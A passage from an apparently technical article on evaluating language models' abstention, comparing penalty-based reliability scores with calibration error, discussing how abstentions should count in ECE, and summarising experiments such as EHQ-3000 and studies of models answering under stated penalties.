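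*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* reports a larger experiment of this kind, in which the language model Qwen3-14B answered 2,000 general-knowledge questions. The researchers compared two ways of deciding which answers to release. One used the model's own probability that its answer was true, recalibrated on 500 other questions. The other used a selector, a version of the model trained on 8,000 graded answers to recognise correct ones. Using the recalibrated probability, they released 20.2% of the answers on average over two thresholds, and 23.0% of those were wrong. Using the selector, they released 30.9%, and 14.5% of those were wrong. These figures imply that the released answers were right for about 26% of questions with the selector, up from 16% with the recalibrated probability, and wrong for about 4.5% with either method.

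On a second set of questions, from a different source, the selector scored higher than the recalibrated probability but lower than a model that always abstains.

Calibration within each group of questions is a stronger requirement, and it does constrain the ranking. Suppose 12 of the 60 questions that A declined are about chemistry, and those are the 12 it would get right. A's confidence of 0.2 is then calibrated over the 60 questions but far too low on chemistry, where its accuracy is 100%. Correcting the confidence for each subject would move those 12 answers to the top of the ranking. Rabanser and Papernot, drawing on earlier theory, show that a second model can predict a classifier's errors better than the classifier's own confidence does only if that confidence is miscalibrated on some group of cases. An ordinary ECE, calculated over all the answers together, doesn't measure calibration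 within groups.

### Does a perfect score prove self-knowledge?

Even a model with the best possible reliability score may not have calibrated confidence. Suppose a model answers the 42 questions it gets right and declines the 58 it would get wrong. No model with the same knowledge could score higher, whatever the penalty for wrong answers.

This record shows that the model put each question on the correct side of one threshold, but not what confidence it would state. If the threshold is 0.5, the model could give each of its 42 right answers a confidence of 0.55, which would give an ECE of 0.45 on the answered questions.

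If every answer is right and the model states a confidence of at least the answering threshold t for each one, the gap between confidence and accuracy is at most 1 − t, which is 0.5 at a penalty of 1 and 0.1 at a penalty of 9. A perfect record under a heavy penalty is therefore evidence that confidence is close to accuracy on the answered questions, provided that the model answers only when its stated confidence is at least t.

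The same threshold says very little about the declined questions. At t = 0.9, the model could state 0.89 for all 58 of them and get none right. With a confidence of 0.9 on the other 42, its ECE over all questions would be

0.42 × 0.1 + 0.58 × 0.89 = 0.56.

A perfect record can also come from luck or an easy test. A model that gets 7% of its answers wrong in the long run still has about a one-in-twenty chance of getting 42 in a row right. A model that knows every answer on the test gets a perfect score without having to judge whether to abstain.

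### Would testing every penalty reveal calibration?

A single penalty for wrong answers tests only one confidence threshold, so an evaluator might score the model under every penalty. This works only if the model decides again under each penalty whether to answer or abstain.

Suppose that, for every threshold t, a language model answers a question exactly when its chance of being right is at least t. Then the highest threshold at which it still answers equals that chance. This is called behavioural calibration, because the model's decisions amount to a calibrated confidence value for every question, even if it never states one.

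Applying new penalties to old answers provides none of this information. A model with C right answers and W wrong ones scores C − LW at every penalty L, so the evaluator can calculate the whole series of scores from two numbers they already had. Ravikumar, who recommends publishing scores over a range of penalties, acknowledges that this only re-scores a model's fixed behaviour. The table compares the two procedures for models A and B. In the last two columns, each model uses its stated confidence to decide whether to answer.

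| Penalty | Threshold | A, old answers | B, old answers | A, deciding again | B, deciding again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 20 | 34 | 20 | 34 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0 | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| 5 | 0.83 | −20 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −60 | −30 | 0 | −30 |
| 19 | 0.95 | −160 | −110 | 0 | −110 |

Rescoring the original answers puts B ahead of A at every penalty, because B has more right answers and fewer wrong ones, so no penalty would reveal B's overconfidence. When the models choose again whether to answer or abstain, A stops answering above a penalty of 3, but B keeps answering, which becomes apparent at a penalty of 9.

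Telling a model the penalty for a wrong answer doesn't guarantee that it will reconsider whether to answer. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested ten models released in 2025, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini, with penalties from 0.1 to 100 stated in the prompt. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge, the models kept answering almost everything, even at penalties that made frequent abstention the best policy. Their stated confidence also hardly changed, and instructing them to use it when deciding made almost no difference. For models like these, running the test again at each penalty would be little better than re-scoring one set of answers with each penalty.

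Models adjusted their abstention more in other experiments. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, the researchers stated the threshold as a percentage and told the model to estimate its chance of being right before choosing. Abstention then depended strongly on the threshold, but the prompt's wording also mattered. Gemma 3 27B abstained on fewer than 5% of questions at most thresholds until the researchers searched through 20 paraphrases of the prompt. The results may differ because Wang and colleagues left the models to convert a penalty into a threshold, but the two studies also used different models and questions.

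### Can a miscalibrated model abstain at the right point?

Ravikumar argues that a model with miscalibrated confidence is "not in fact abstaining below" the threshold, no matter how often it abstains. If this were right, good decisions about when to abstain would be evidence of calibration after all.

Model B is a counterexample. At a penalty of 1, it answers a group of questions on which it is right 84% of the time and declines a group on which it is never right. Both decisions are correct, even though its stated confidence is wrong for both groups. If a model decides whether to answer by comparing its stated confidence with a threshold, miscalibration causes a wrong decision only when the threshold lies between that confidence and the true chance of being right. Ravikumar's claim therefore holds for only some thresholds.

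A model that decides whether to answer by something other than its stated confidence could abstain correctly at every threshold and still state the wrong numbers. There is evidence that models do use something other than the stated number. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* tested GPT-4o on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, first without an option to abstain and then with one. The study derived a confidence from the model's token probabilities in the first round and recalibrated it on separate questions. This confidence predicted abstentions in the second round far better than the difficulty or topic of the question did. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%, although the prompt gave no threshold.

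To test whether confidence caused the abstentions, the researchers added patterns typical of high or low confidence to the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B. The model abstained 66.5% of the time with the strongest low-confidence pattern and 7.0% of the time with the strongest high-confidence one. The confidence that models stated in words also helped predict abstention, but it separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the token probabilities did. The researchers interpret both measures as partial readings of a richer internal signal. If so, the stated number could be miscalibrated without the decisions to answer or abstain being poor.

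Wang and colleagues found an even wider gap between models' stated confidence and their decisions to answer or abstain. On Humanity's Last Exam with penalties of 10 or more, the two matched only 12% to 62% of the time, depending on the model.

However, a useful internal signal doesn't guarantee good decisions. GPT-4o's recalibrated token confidence had an ECE of only 0.046 and a 90% chance of being higher for a right answer than for a wrong one. Yet when GPT-4o could abstain, it declined 56.6% of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%. With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, it would have scored 16.6 points per hundred questions, against 27.4 for answering everything. GPT-4o was prompted to be cautious and wasn't given a penalty, so it wasn't optimising for this score, but it clearly made poor use of the available confidence signal when choosing which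 questions to answer.

### What a reliability score does imply

A penalty score above 0 means that the model's selective accuracy on the test was above the threshold. Ravikumar uses this over a range of penalties to show how harmful an error can become before a model's answers stop being worth having. With their original answers, A reaches that point at a penalty of 3 and B at 5.25. For someone who receives only the answers and is harmed by errors as much as the penalty assumes, the model with the higher score is the better choice, regardless of its calibration.

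The score can also be evidence about calibration, but mostly when it is bad. If a model answers only when its stated confidence is at least t, and its selective accuracy s is below t, then its average confidence on those answers is above its accuracy, and its ECE on them is at least t − s. For example, at a penalty of 9, t is 0.9, and B's score of −30 on 50 answers implies a selective accuracy of 0.84. An evaluator who knows that B answers only when its stated confidence is at least 0.9 can conclude, without seeing any of the confidence values, that its ECE is at least 0.06, although it is actually 0.15.

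The condition is essential, because a negative score can also come from a model that states sensible confidence and ignores it.

Wang and colleagues made the condition true by replacing the models' own decisions with the correct threshold applied to their stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam at penalties of 10 or more, this improved the average score of all ten models, so their stated confidence contained useful information that they had not acted on. But all ten averages were still below 0, the score for declining every question. GPT-5 nano's average was close enough to 0 that chance could explain the difference. The negative scores of the other nine point to overconfidence, and direct measurement also showed poor calibration, with ECE between 0.47 and 0.85 across the ten models.

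## Which questions count when a model abstains

An abstention contains no answer to grade, so an evaluator calculating expected calibration error (ECE) has to choose whether to leave abstentions out, replace them with forced answers, or count them as wrong at whatever confidence the model stated.

Suppose an evaluator asks a model 100 questions. The model answers 60 of them, each with a confidence of 0.9, and gets 48 right. It abstains on the other 40. When the evaluator then asks for its best guess on those, it gives each guess a confidence of 0.5 and gets 4 right.

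| Questions counted | Calculation | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Answered questions only | 0.9 − 0.8 | 0.10 |
| All questions, with forced answers | 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.4 | 0.22 |
| All questions, abstentions wrong at confidence 0 | 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 | 0.06 |
| All questions, abstentions wrong at confidence 0.95 | 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.95 | 0.44 |

The highest figure is seven times the lowest, even though in every row the model gives the same 60 answers and scores 36 points at a penalty of 1.

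When forced to answer the 40 questions it abstained on, the model gives its guesses a confidence of 0.5, but only 10% of them are right. This overconfidence doesn't show up in the questions it chose to answer, but it would lose points at a low penalty for wrong answers. At a penalty of 0.5, for example, a model that follows its stated confidence would answer all 40 and lose 14 points on them (4 − 36 × 0.5).

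### What the number beside an abstention refers to

The last two rows of the table differ only in the number the model wrote after "I don't know". A 0 may mean that the model gave no answer that could be right, while a 0.95 may be its confidence that it should decline.

If 0.95 is the model's confidence that its best guess would have been wrong, the number is reasonable. That guess would have been wrong on 36 of the 40 questions, or 90%, which is close to the stated 95%. The table shows a gap of 0.95 only because the evaluator treated the number as the model's confidence that its reply contains a correct answer.

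*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) leaves abstentions out of its calibration measure because ECE needs the confidence and the grade to refer to the same proposition, and the fourteen models it tested did not report confidence consistently after abstaining. The prompt told them to write 0, but they variously wrote 0, 1 or a value such as 0.95.

If confidence is set to 0 for every abstention, the evaluator still has to decide how to grade the abstention. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested small models that answer from documents supplied with the question. One of its abstention policies set confidence to 0 when it made a model abstain. The policy's average ECE was 0.141 in one condition and a much worse 0.950 in another, where abstaining was the right response. An ECE that high suggests that the study graded justified abstentions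 as correct, since a confidence of 0 on a correct reply gives a gap of 1.

### Calibration on the answered questions

The version that counts only answered questions has its own name and literature. Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022), in *Calibrated Selective Classification*, call a model selectively calibrated if, for every confidence value p that it uses on the cases it accepts,

P(correct | confidence = p, accepted) = p.

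Selective calibration error measures the distance from this condition:

average over accepted cases of | P(correct | confidence, accepted) − confidence |.

This is ordinary ECE restricted to the accepted cases. Fisch and colleagues also define versions that square the gaps or take the largest one, and use those in their experiments.

A model that decides whether to answer based only on its stated confidence treats all answers with the same confidence alike. If it is perfectly calibrated on all questions, including those it would answer only if forced, it is therefore also perfectly calibrated on the questions it chooses to answer.

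A model can become less calibrated on the questions it answers if it uses information other than its stated confidence to decide when to abstain. Suppose a model would answer 100 questions with a confidence of 0.6 each and get 60 right, for an ECE of 0. If it instead declines 20 questions it would have got wrong, it gets 60 of 80 right, or 75%. Its stated confidence is still 0.6, so its ECE on answered questions rises to 0.15, even though its score at a penalty of 1 per wrong answer doubles from 20 to 40. The model is now underconfident because its stated confidence doesn't reflect the information it used to abstain.

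### Lowering the error by choosing what to answer

Fisch and colleagues wanted a system that abstains when its confidence is untrustworthy, rather than when its answer is likely to be wrong. Their main example is a program that estimates a patient's risk of lung cancer from a scan. If a patient's true risk is 30%, predicting "no cancer" will probably be right, but a doctor planning care needs to know that the risk is 30%. An ordinary selective classifier might answer only the clear cases, where a prediction helps the doctor least. Their system can still give a prediction for a case it rejects, as long as it withholds or flags its confidence.

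They illustrate the idea with a predictor that faces two kinds of case. For the first kind, the event happens exactly as often as the predictor states. For the second, it happens more often, by an amount Δ. If the first kind makes up a share ξ of all cases, the calibration error over all cases is about

Δ(1 − ξ).

With Δ = 0.2 and ξ = 0.6, that is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. (The exact figure is slightly lower, because a probability can't exceed 1.) If the system accepts only cases of the first kind, its coverage falls to 60% and its selective calibration error falls to 0. The predictor's probabilities are unchanged, and those for the second kind are as wrong as before.

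A cutoff on confidence couldn't have achieved this, because both kinds of case have the same range of confidence values. Fisch and colleagues therefore trained a selector on features such as the predictor's confidence and how unusual the input looked. On distorted images and lung scans, their selectors reduced calibration error, averaged over coverage levels, by 18% to 25% compared with common methods such as keeping the most confident predictions.

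A lower ECE on answered questions can therefore come from better confidence values or from a different choice of questions to answer, and an evaluator can't tell which from the ECE alone.

### When calibration and accuracy pull apart

Selecting for calibration can also mean rejecting good answers. *Improving Predictor Reliability with Selective Recalibration* (Zollo, Deng and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that gives two groups of cases the same confidence of 0.7, although it is right on 99% of one group and 70% of the other. Rejecting the 99% group would make the system well calibrated but lower its selective accuracy.

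Zollo and colleagues combined recalibration, which corrects a model's confidence values, with a selector, which drops cases that the correction doesn't fit. They proved that, in a simple model of data containing outliers, the two steps together can bring the calibration error to 0, but neither can alone. Ordinary cases and outliers need different corrections, and temperature scaling adjusts only one number, which can fit the ordinary cases once the selector removes the outliers.

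The method was tested on two image tasks whose test images differed from those used for fitting. In RxRx1, a classifier must identify which of 1,139 genetic treatments a sample of cells received. CIFAR-100-C contains distorted pictures of everyday objects in 100 categories. The figures for methods that reject cases are averages over coverage levels from 50% to 100%.

| Method | RxRx1 ECE | RxRx1 accuracy | CIFAR-100-C ECE | CIFAR-100-C accuracy |
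|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original confidence, all cases | 0.308 | 27.4% | 0.071 | 43.8% |
| Temperature scaling, all cases | 0.055 | 27.4% | 0.041 | 43.8% |
| Scaling, then rejecting the least confident | 0.071 | 35.3% | 0.048 | 55.3% |
| Scaling and selector trained together | 0.039 | 21.8% | 0.026 | 50.0% |

On RxRx1, the trained selector improved ECE but lowered accuracy, because it tended to reject cases with higher confidence, where the model was also more often right. On CIFAR-100-C, it tended to reject cases with lower confidence, and both measures improved.

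Rejecting the least confident cases, as many systems do, had the opposite effect, raising accuracy on both tasks but worsening ECE compared with temperature scaling alone. This is direct evidence that a reliability score can improve while calibration on the answered cases gets worse. Temperature scaling, not selection, produced most of the improvement in ECE, especially on RxRx1.

These experiments used image classifiers, and the effects may differ in size for language models. Researchers still use the approach. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (Huang, 2026) combines it with other training methods, using a selector that abstains where it predicts poor calibration.

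### Does abstaining shrink ECE?

Mohammad and Hasan (2026), in *Coherence Under Commitment*, argue that a model can improve its ECE simply by abstaining more. They state as a proposition that ECE over all questions is at most

coverage × ECE on answered questions,

so a model that halves its coverage can halve its apparent ECE without becoming better calibrated on the answers it gives.

Their proof assumes that abstentions add nothing to the error but still count in the total number of questions. That is the third row of the first table, where 0.6 × 0.10 gives 0.06. The general relation, when answered and declined questions fall into separate bins, is

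ECE on all questions = coverage × ECE on answered questions + (1 − coverage) × ECE on declined questions.

The proposition holds only if the last term is 0. If the example model is forced to answer every question, its ECE on the questions it would have declined is 0.4, and its total is 0.22 instead of 0.06. If each abstention is counted as a wrong answer with 0.95 confidence, abstaining more would make the total worse.

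The proposition also does not apply to an ECE that excludes abstentions, because halving coverage then does not automatically change the score. Elsewhere in the paper, Mohammad and Hasan describe standard ECE as excluding abstentions. Their warning is valid for evaluators who count every abstention as a wrong answer with a confidence of 0, because this rewards abstention in a measure that is supposed to be about confidence.

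Their example is Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, tested on 204 logic problems. For each problem, they asked it whether a conclusion followed from the premises and whether the opposite conclusion did, and recorded the probability it gave to "yes" each time. They counted the model as committing to an answer only if one probability was at least 0.6 and exceeded the other by at least 0.1. It committed on 15 problems (7.4%) and got 80% of those right. Its ECE on those 15 was 0.089, the lowest they report.

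Mohammad and Hasan say that their proposition explains why this model looked well calibrated. But the ECE of 0.089 was computed only on answered questions, so the proposition doesn't apply to it. The small sample is a better explanation. A perfectly calibrated model that gave 15 answers a confidence of 0.8 would have an average measured ECE of about 0.08 by chance. And 12 right answers out of 15 are compatible with a long-run accuracy anywhere from about 52% to 96%, so the result doesn't show whether the model is well or badly calibrated.

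When ECE is computed only on answered questions, the more a model abstains, the fewer answers remain for testing its confidence. A model that abstains heavily can therefore have a low ECE that is only weak evidence of good calibration.

### Asking for a best guess after each abstention

Requiring a best guess even when the model abstains keeps every question in the calculation. The prompt in *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this. It offers the model 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know", so the confidence threshold for answering is 0.7. It also lists five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. The model either answers and states its confidence, or writes "I don't know" followed by its best guess and its confidence in that guess. It keeps the 0.4 points whether or not the guess is right.

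PopQA is a collection of 14,267 factual questions. With a plain prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 96.5% of them and got 52.3% of those answers wrong. With the I-CALM prompt, it answered 56.4% of the questions and got 35.5% of those answers wrong.

If the best guesses count as answers, the model got 45% of all the questions right with the I-CALM prompt and about 46% with the plain prompt. The improvement therefore came from a change in which questions the model answered, while its knowledge stayed almost the same. The figures also imply that only about 20% of the best guesses were right, so most of the abstentions were justified.

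The model still answered too often given the reward. Its answers were right 64.5% of the time, below the 70% threshold, and it earned 4,823 points. It would have earned 5,707 by declining every question.

Zong and colleagues report ECE both on answered questions alone and on all questions, with best guesses included. For GPT-5 mini, including the guesses lowered ECE from 0.147 to 0.104. The model stated a confidence near 0.3 for many of its guesses, not far above the 20% of guesses it got right, so including them reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, including the guesses raised ECE from 0.308 to 0.332, so neither version is always the stricter test.

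### Does a forced answer show what the model would have said?

A forced answer stands in for the answer the model would have given if it hadn't abstained, which nobody can observe directly. Because 45% and 46% are so close, they suggest that GPT-5 mini's guesses were, on average, about as good as its ordinary answers.

Another experiment by Zong and colleagues gives a reason for caution. They repeated the test with only one of the five principles in the prompt, the one against making assumptions without evidence. The share of answers that were wrong hardly changed, at 36.5%, and the total reward implies that coverage was also about the same, at 56%. But overall accuracy with best guesses fell from 45% to 38.6%, which implies that only about 6% of the best guesses were right, down from 20%.

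The change in the prompt can't have removed the model's knowledge. The instruction to avoid unsupported assumptions plausibly also discouraged it from making real guesses, even when the prompt asked for one. If its confidence in those guesses had stayed near 0.3, the gap on declined questions would have grown from about 0.1 to about 0.24. An evaluator would then have measured worse calibration, even though the model answered and abstained almost as before.

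The format may matter too. In I-CALM, the model guesses in the same reply as "I don't know", after it has already expressed doubt, and nothing depends on whether the guess is right. Asking the question again separately, as Moon did, removes the earlier "I don't know", but it also changes the prompt, and an unsure model may give a different answer each time.

*Good Memory Has ECC* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, avoids forcing an answer. It puts the same questions to a model under two rules. Under the lenient rule, a correct answer earns 3 points, a wrong one loses 1, and the model is told to answer if it is more than 25% confident. The strict rule raises that threshold to 80%. The researchers then compare the accuracy of the lenient-rule answers on questions the model still answered under the strict rule with their accuracy on questions it declined under the strict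 rule.

Suppose a model chooses to answer 80 questions under the lenient rule, though it could abstain. Under the strict rule, it answers 50 of them and declines the other 30. Its lenient answers were 90% right on the 50 questions it still answers and 40% right on the 30 it declines. This difference of 50 percentage points shows that it declined the harder questions.

This method can't cover questions the model declines under both rules, and those questions are probably the ones it knows least about. It also works only if the model responds to the stated threshold, and many models barely do. Forced answers cover every question but depend more on the wording of the prompt. An evaluator who uses them should publish that wording and report how many "best guesses" were blank or repeated the abstention.

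### Choosing the version that fits the purpose

Each version of ECE suits a different use.

| What the evaluator wants to know | Questions to count |
|---|---|
| Can a reader trust the confidence beside an answer the model chose to give? | Answered questions only |
| Does the model's confidence match its accuracy across the whole test? | All questions, with forced answers |
| Was its confidence low enough on the questions it declined? | Declined questions only, with forced answers |

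Counting abstentions as wrong answers serves none of these purposes. If the model gives a confidence of 0 after every abstention, the result is coverage multiplied by the ECE on answered questions, two numbers that are clearer when reported separately. If the model gives any other confidence, the result depends on what the model uses that number to represent.

Ravikumar recommends scoring confidence on the answered questions only, with a measure such as the Brier score, and reporting it next to the penalty score and the abstention rate. The stated aim is to check the calibration that makes a model's decisions optimal under the penalty score, but answered questions provide only half of that check. If a model declines 40 questions at a confidence of 0.1 but would have got 30 of them right, it scores lower than it would have by answering them, at any ordinary penalty. Its confidence on the answered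 questions doesn't reveal this. Ravikumar's proposal protects readers of the answers, but testing the decision to abstain also requires making the model answer the questions it declined.

Evaluators should state which set of questions each measure covers. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* defines these sets before giving results.

### Why comparisons need matched coverage

ECE on answered questions can change with coverage even if the model's confidence values stay the same. For example, the earlier model gives 50 answers a confidence of 0.9 and gets 80% of them right, gives 30 a confidence of 0.6 and gets 60% right, and gives 20 a confidence of 0.3 and gets 40% right. The table shows how ECE changes if the model answers only when its confidence is above a cutoff.

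| Lowest confidence at which it answers | Coverage | Selective accuracy | ECE on answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.66 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.725 | 0.0625 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.10 |

Selective accuracy rises steadily as the model abstains more often, while ECE falls slightly and then rises. If these rows came from three different models, a reader might conclude the second was the best calibrated, even though all three had identical confidence values.

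Evaluators can reduce this problem by comparing models at the same coverage. They take the model that answered more questions and keep only its most confident answers, so that both models have the same number. Zong and colleagues did this on SimpleQA Verified, a set of hard factual questions. GPT-5 mini answered 73.6% of them with the I-CALM prompt and got 87.1% of those answers wrong. When they simply asked for confidence and kept the most confident 73.6% of answers, 84.6% were wrong, so the simpler method was better at selecting which questions to answer. I-CALM had the better ECE on the answers, at 0.520 against 0.583, though both are very poor. A third prompt, which merely allowed "I don't know", had the lowest error rate, at 82.2%, but with it the model answered just 15.7% of the questions.

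Two systems with equal coverage may still have answered different questions. In another of Zong and colleagues' tests on PopQA, GPT-5 mini answered 29.8% of the questions when the prompt stated the rewards but didn't ask for confidence, and 24.3% of its answers were wrong. When the prompt also asked for confidence, the model answered 67.9%, with 41.0% wrong. But on the questions it had answered with the first prompt, its error rate with the second was only 19.7%, so the higher overall rate came from the extra questions. When two systems answer different questions, an evaluator can compare their ECE on the questions that both answered, or use forced answers to compare them on the whole test.

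## What experiments show about the two measures

Invented examples show that a reliability score and calibration can diverge, but not how often they do in real models. To find out, researchers have compared many models on the same questions and measured one model before and after training.

### Fourteen models at the edge of their knowledge

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* compares the two measures directly. The researchers wrote a benchmark, EHQ-3000, of 3,000 questions that models should mostly be unable to answer. A quarter are about invented people, places and works, a quarter about events more recent than the models' training data, and a quarter about real but very obscure facts. The rest ask for a value that the researchers blacked out of a document supplied with the question.

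In August 2026, the researchers tested 15 models on the questions, without search tools or written reasoning. They dropped one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, because its provider had cut off a third of its answers mid-sentence. A program sorted the other models' replies into abstentions, hedged answers, plain right answers and plain wrong answers. The researchers call the share of replies that were abstentions or hedged answers "restraint". Their calibration score is 1 minus the expected calibration error (ECE) of the plain answers, so higher is better.

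Across the fourteen models, the correlation between restraint and calibration was 0.33 (95% interval −0.20 to 0.67). This range includes a weak negative correlation, no correlation and a fairly strong positive one, so the result doesn't establish whether the two measures are related.

The table shows four of the models. The last two columns are calculated from the published scores. The penalty score is per 100 questions and counts hedged answers as 0.

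| Model | Restraint | Calibration (1 − ECE) | Right among plain answers | Score at a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 0.74 | 0.86 | 39% | −6 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.86 | 0.58 | 20% | −8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.57 | 0.26 | 9% | −36 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.28 | 0.63 | 12% | −54 |

Claude 4.5 Haiku had the highest restraint of the fourteen models and gave a plain answer to only 14% of the questions. GPT-5.4-mini answered 72% and was right less often, but its confidence was slightly closer to its accuracy. Claude 4.5 Haiku is the better choice for someone who wants few false statements, but its much better penalty score does not mean that its confidence was more accurate.

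Calibration is more closely related to the penalty score than to restraint. Across the fourteen models, its correlation with the penalty score is about 0.51, with an interval from roughly −0.03 to 0.82. But most of this correlation comes from one company's models. The four Claude models had the four highest restraint scores and, on average, better calibration than the rest. Among the other ten, the correlation with calibration is only about 0.05 for the penalty score and about −0.33 for restraint. The link may reflect how one company trains its models rather than a general tendency for cautious models to be well calibrated.

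### Newer versions of the same models

Comparing a model with its predecessor removes some of the differences between companies. The study includes four such pairs.

| Older and newer model | Restraint | Calibration (1 − ECE) | Score at a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.859, 0.861 | 0.484, 0.583 | −8.3, −8.4 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, Claude 5 Sonnet | 0.822, 0.737 | 0.600, 0.857 | −7.4, −5.7 |
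| GPT-4o mini, GPT-5.4-mini | 0.275, 0.280 | 0.304, 0.631 | −58.2, −54.2 |
| Llama 3 70B, Llama 4 Maverick | 0.365, 0.425 | 0.537, 0.606 | −48.3, −40.4 |

Calibration improved in every pair. Restraint rose clearly only in the Llama pair, and it fell in the Sonnet pair. The two Haiku models have practically the same reliability score, although ECE fell from 0.52 to 0.42. GPT-5.4-mini's calibration score is more than double its predecessor's, with almost no change in restraint.

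Four pairs are too few to establish a trend. Even if the newer model does better in all four, the exact test that the researchers used can't give a p-value below 0.125.

### Why the study left out abstentions

The models often did not follow the instruction to write a confidence of 0 after abstaining. Depending on the model, they wrote 0 for between 6.9% and 79.6% of abstentions, with a median of 35.6%. When they didn't write 0, eleven of the fourteen models mostly wrote 1, apparently to mark that they had abstained.

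An earlier version of the calibration measure included the numbers models wrote when they abstained. Removing these numbers lowered the score of Amazon's Nova Micro by 0.225 and raised that of Claude 5 Sonnet by 0.145. The earlier score depended partly on whether a model followed the instruction to write 0 when abstaining. This effect was larger for models that abstained more, so it would have distorted any comparison between restraint and calibration.

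### How far to trust the result

The automatic labels are a serious weakness. Two people independently labelled 560 of the replies and agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.91 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). The program's labels had a kappa of only 0.41 against the final human labels, or 0.67 when replies were sorted only into plain answers and everything else. The program also labelled 23% of the replies that people had judged to be abstentions or hedges as plain answers, so these were included in the calibration score.

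The program understated restraint by 0.14 on average, but by about 0.12 less for the Claude models than for the others. The Claude models produce the positive correlation, so part of it may come from the labelling.

The calibration score (ECE) also has an unusual meaning on these questions, because no plain answer about an invented person or a blacked-out value counts as correct. For those two categories, ECE is the model's average confidence in its false answers. Questions about obscure facts supplied 83% of the correct answers. When the researchers gave the four categories equal weight in the calibration score, Claude 5 Sonnet dropped from first to fourth on their overall measure.

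High restraint could also mean that a model declines too readily. The researchers checked this for the documents by restoring the missing values. Models abstained or hedged on 96.6% of the blacked-out versions and answered 99.2% of the restored ones correctly, so they were responding to the missing information. The researchers did not run this check on the other three categories.

### Ten models under a stated penalty

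EHQ-3000 measured how often models abstained, but not whether they abstained at the right point. Wang and colleagues tested this by comparing each model's score with what it would have earned by answering only when its stated confidence reached the threshold. Their ten models kept answering almost everything at stated penalties from 0.1 to 100.

The average score per question was divided by 1 + L, where L is the penalty, so that results for different penalties could be compared. The table gives results for six of the models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. "Agreement" is the share of questions on which the model's decision to answer or abstain matched the one implied by its stated confidence.

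| Model | ECE | Average confidence | Agreement | Score, own decisions | Score, following stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Think | 0.474 | 0.761 | 0.119 | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.479 | 0.506 | 0.192 | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.499 | 0.888 | 0.403 | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.726 | 0.847 | 0.619 | −0.775 | −0.462 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.841 | 0.907 | 0.148 | −0.853 | −0.169 |
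| Gemma 3n | 0.846 | 0.875 | 0.373 | −0.862 | −0.295 |

DeepSeek-V3.2-Think had the lowest ECE of the ten models and also the lowest agreement. At a penalty of 10, the threshold for answering is 0.91. The model's average confidence was 0.76, so by its own estimates it should have declined most questions, but it answered them. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest agreement despite a much worse ECE. A model that answers everything can achieve perfect agreement by always stating a confidence of 1, so high agreement may only mean that a model is overconfident both in the confidence it states and in its decisions to answer.

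The rule raised scores by 0.31 to 0.69, largely by making the models answer less often. GPT-5 nano improved most because the rule would have made it decline nearly everything. Its average confidence was only 0.51, far below every threshold in this range.

On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the rule brought three of the ten models above 0 at these penalties. The best score was only 0.007, so even there the models' confidence identified few answers worth giving. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the rule lowered GPT-5 nano's score from 0.005 to 0.002. The model's stated confidence averaged 0.81, but it got about 97% of the problems right. Because it was underconfident, the rule made it withhold correct answers.

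### How accuracy can drive both measures

Calibration and the reliability score are strongly linked in these data, even though the DeepSeek result suggests that calibration and good decisions are separate. Ranking the ten models on Humanity's Last Exam by ECE gives nearly the same order as ranking them by the score from their own decisions. The rank correlation between better calibration and a better score, calculated from the published results, is about 0.87 on that benchmark and about 0.8 on the other two.

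This link can exist even if the models don't use their confidence to decide whether to answer. Suppose a model answers every question, with accuracy a and average confidence m. Its score divided by 1 + L is then a − t, where t is the threshold. If the model is overconfident at every confidence level, its ECE is m − a.

A more accurate model therefore has a higher score and a lower ECE if average confidence is the same. For example, suppose two models answer every question with a confidence of 0.9, and one gets 40% right and the other 10%. Their ECEs are 0.5 and 0.8. At a penalty of 9, their scores are −0.5 and −0.8. The two measures agree perfectly, although neither model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones and neither model abstains.

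The models that Wang and colleagues tested come close to this case. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini stated almost the same average confidence, 0.89 and 0.91, but had ECEs of 0.50 and 0.84. The difference must come mainly from accuracy, which can be estimated from these figures as roughly 39% and 7%. GPT-5 nano is an exception because its fairly low ECE came from its lower stated confidence.

The correlation of 0.87 is therefore weak evidence that calibration improves a model's decisions. To test that, an evaluator should compare models of similar accuracy, or keep the answers fixed and change only the confidence values.

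### Accuracy doesn't always improve calibration

The gap between average confidence and accuracy may not shrink when both rise. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, found this pattern in an earlier generation of models. They put about 21,400 multiple-choice questions to 14 chat models, using two prompt wordings, and took the probability of the chosen letter as the model's confidence.

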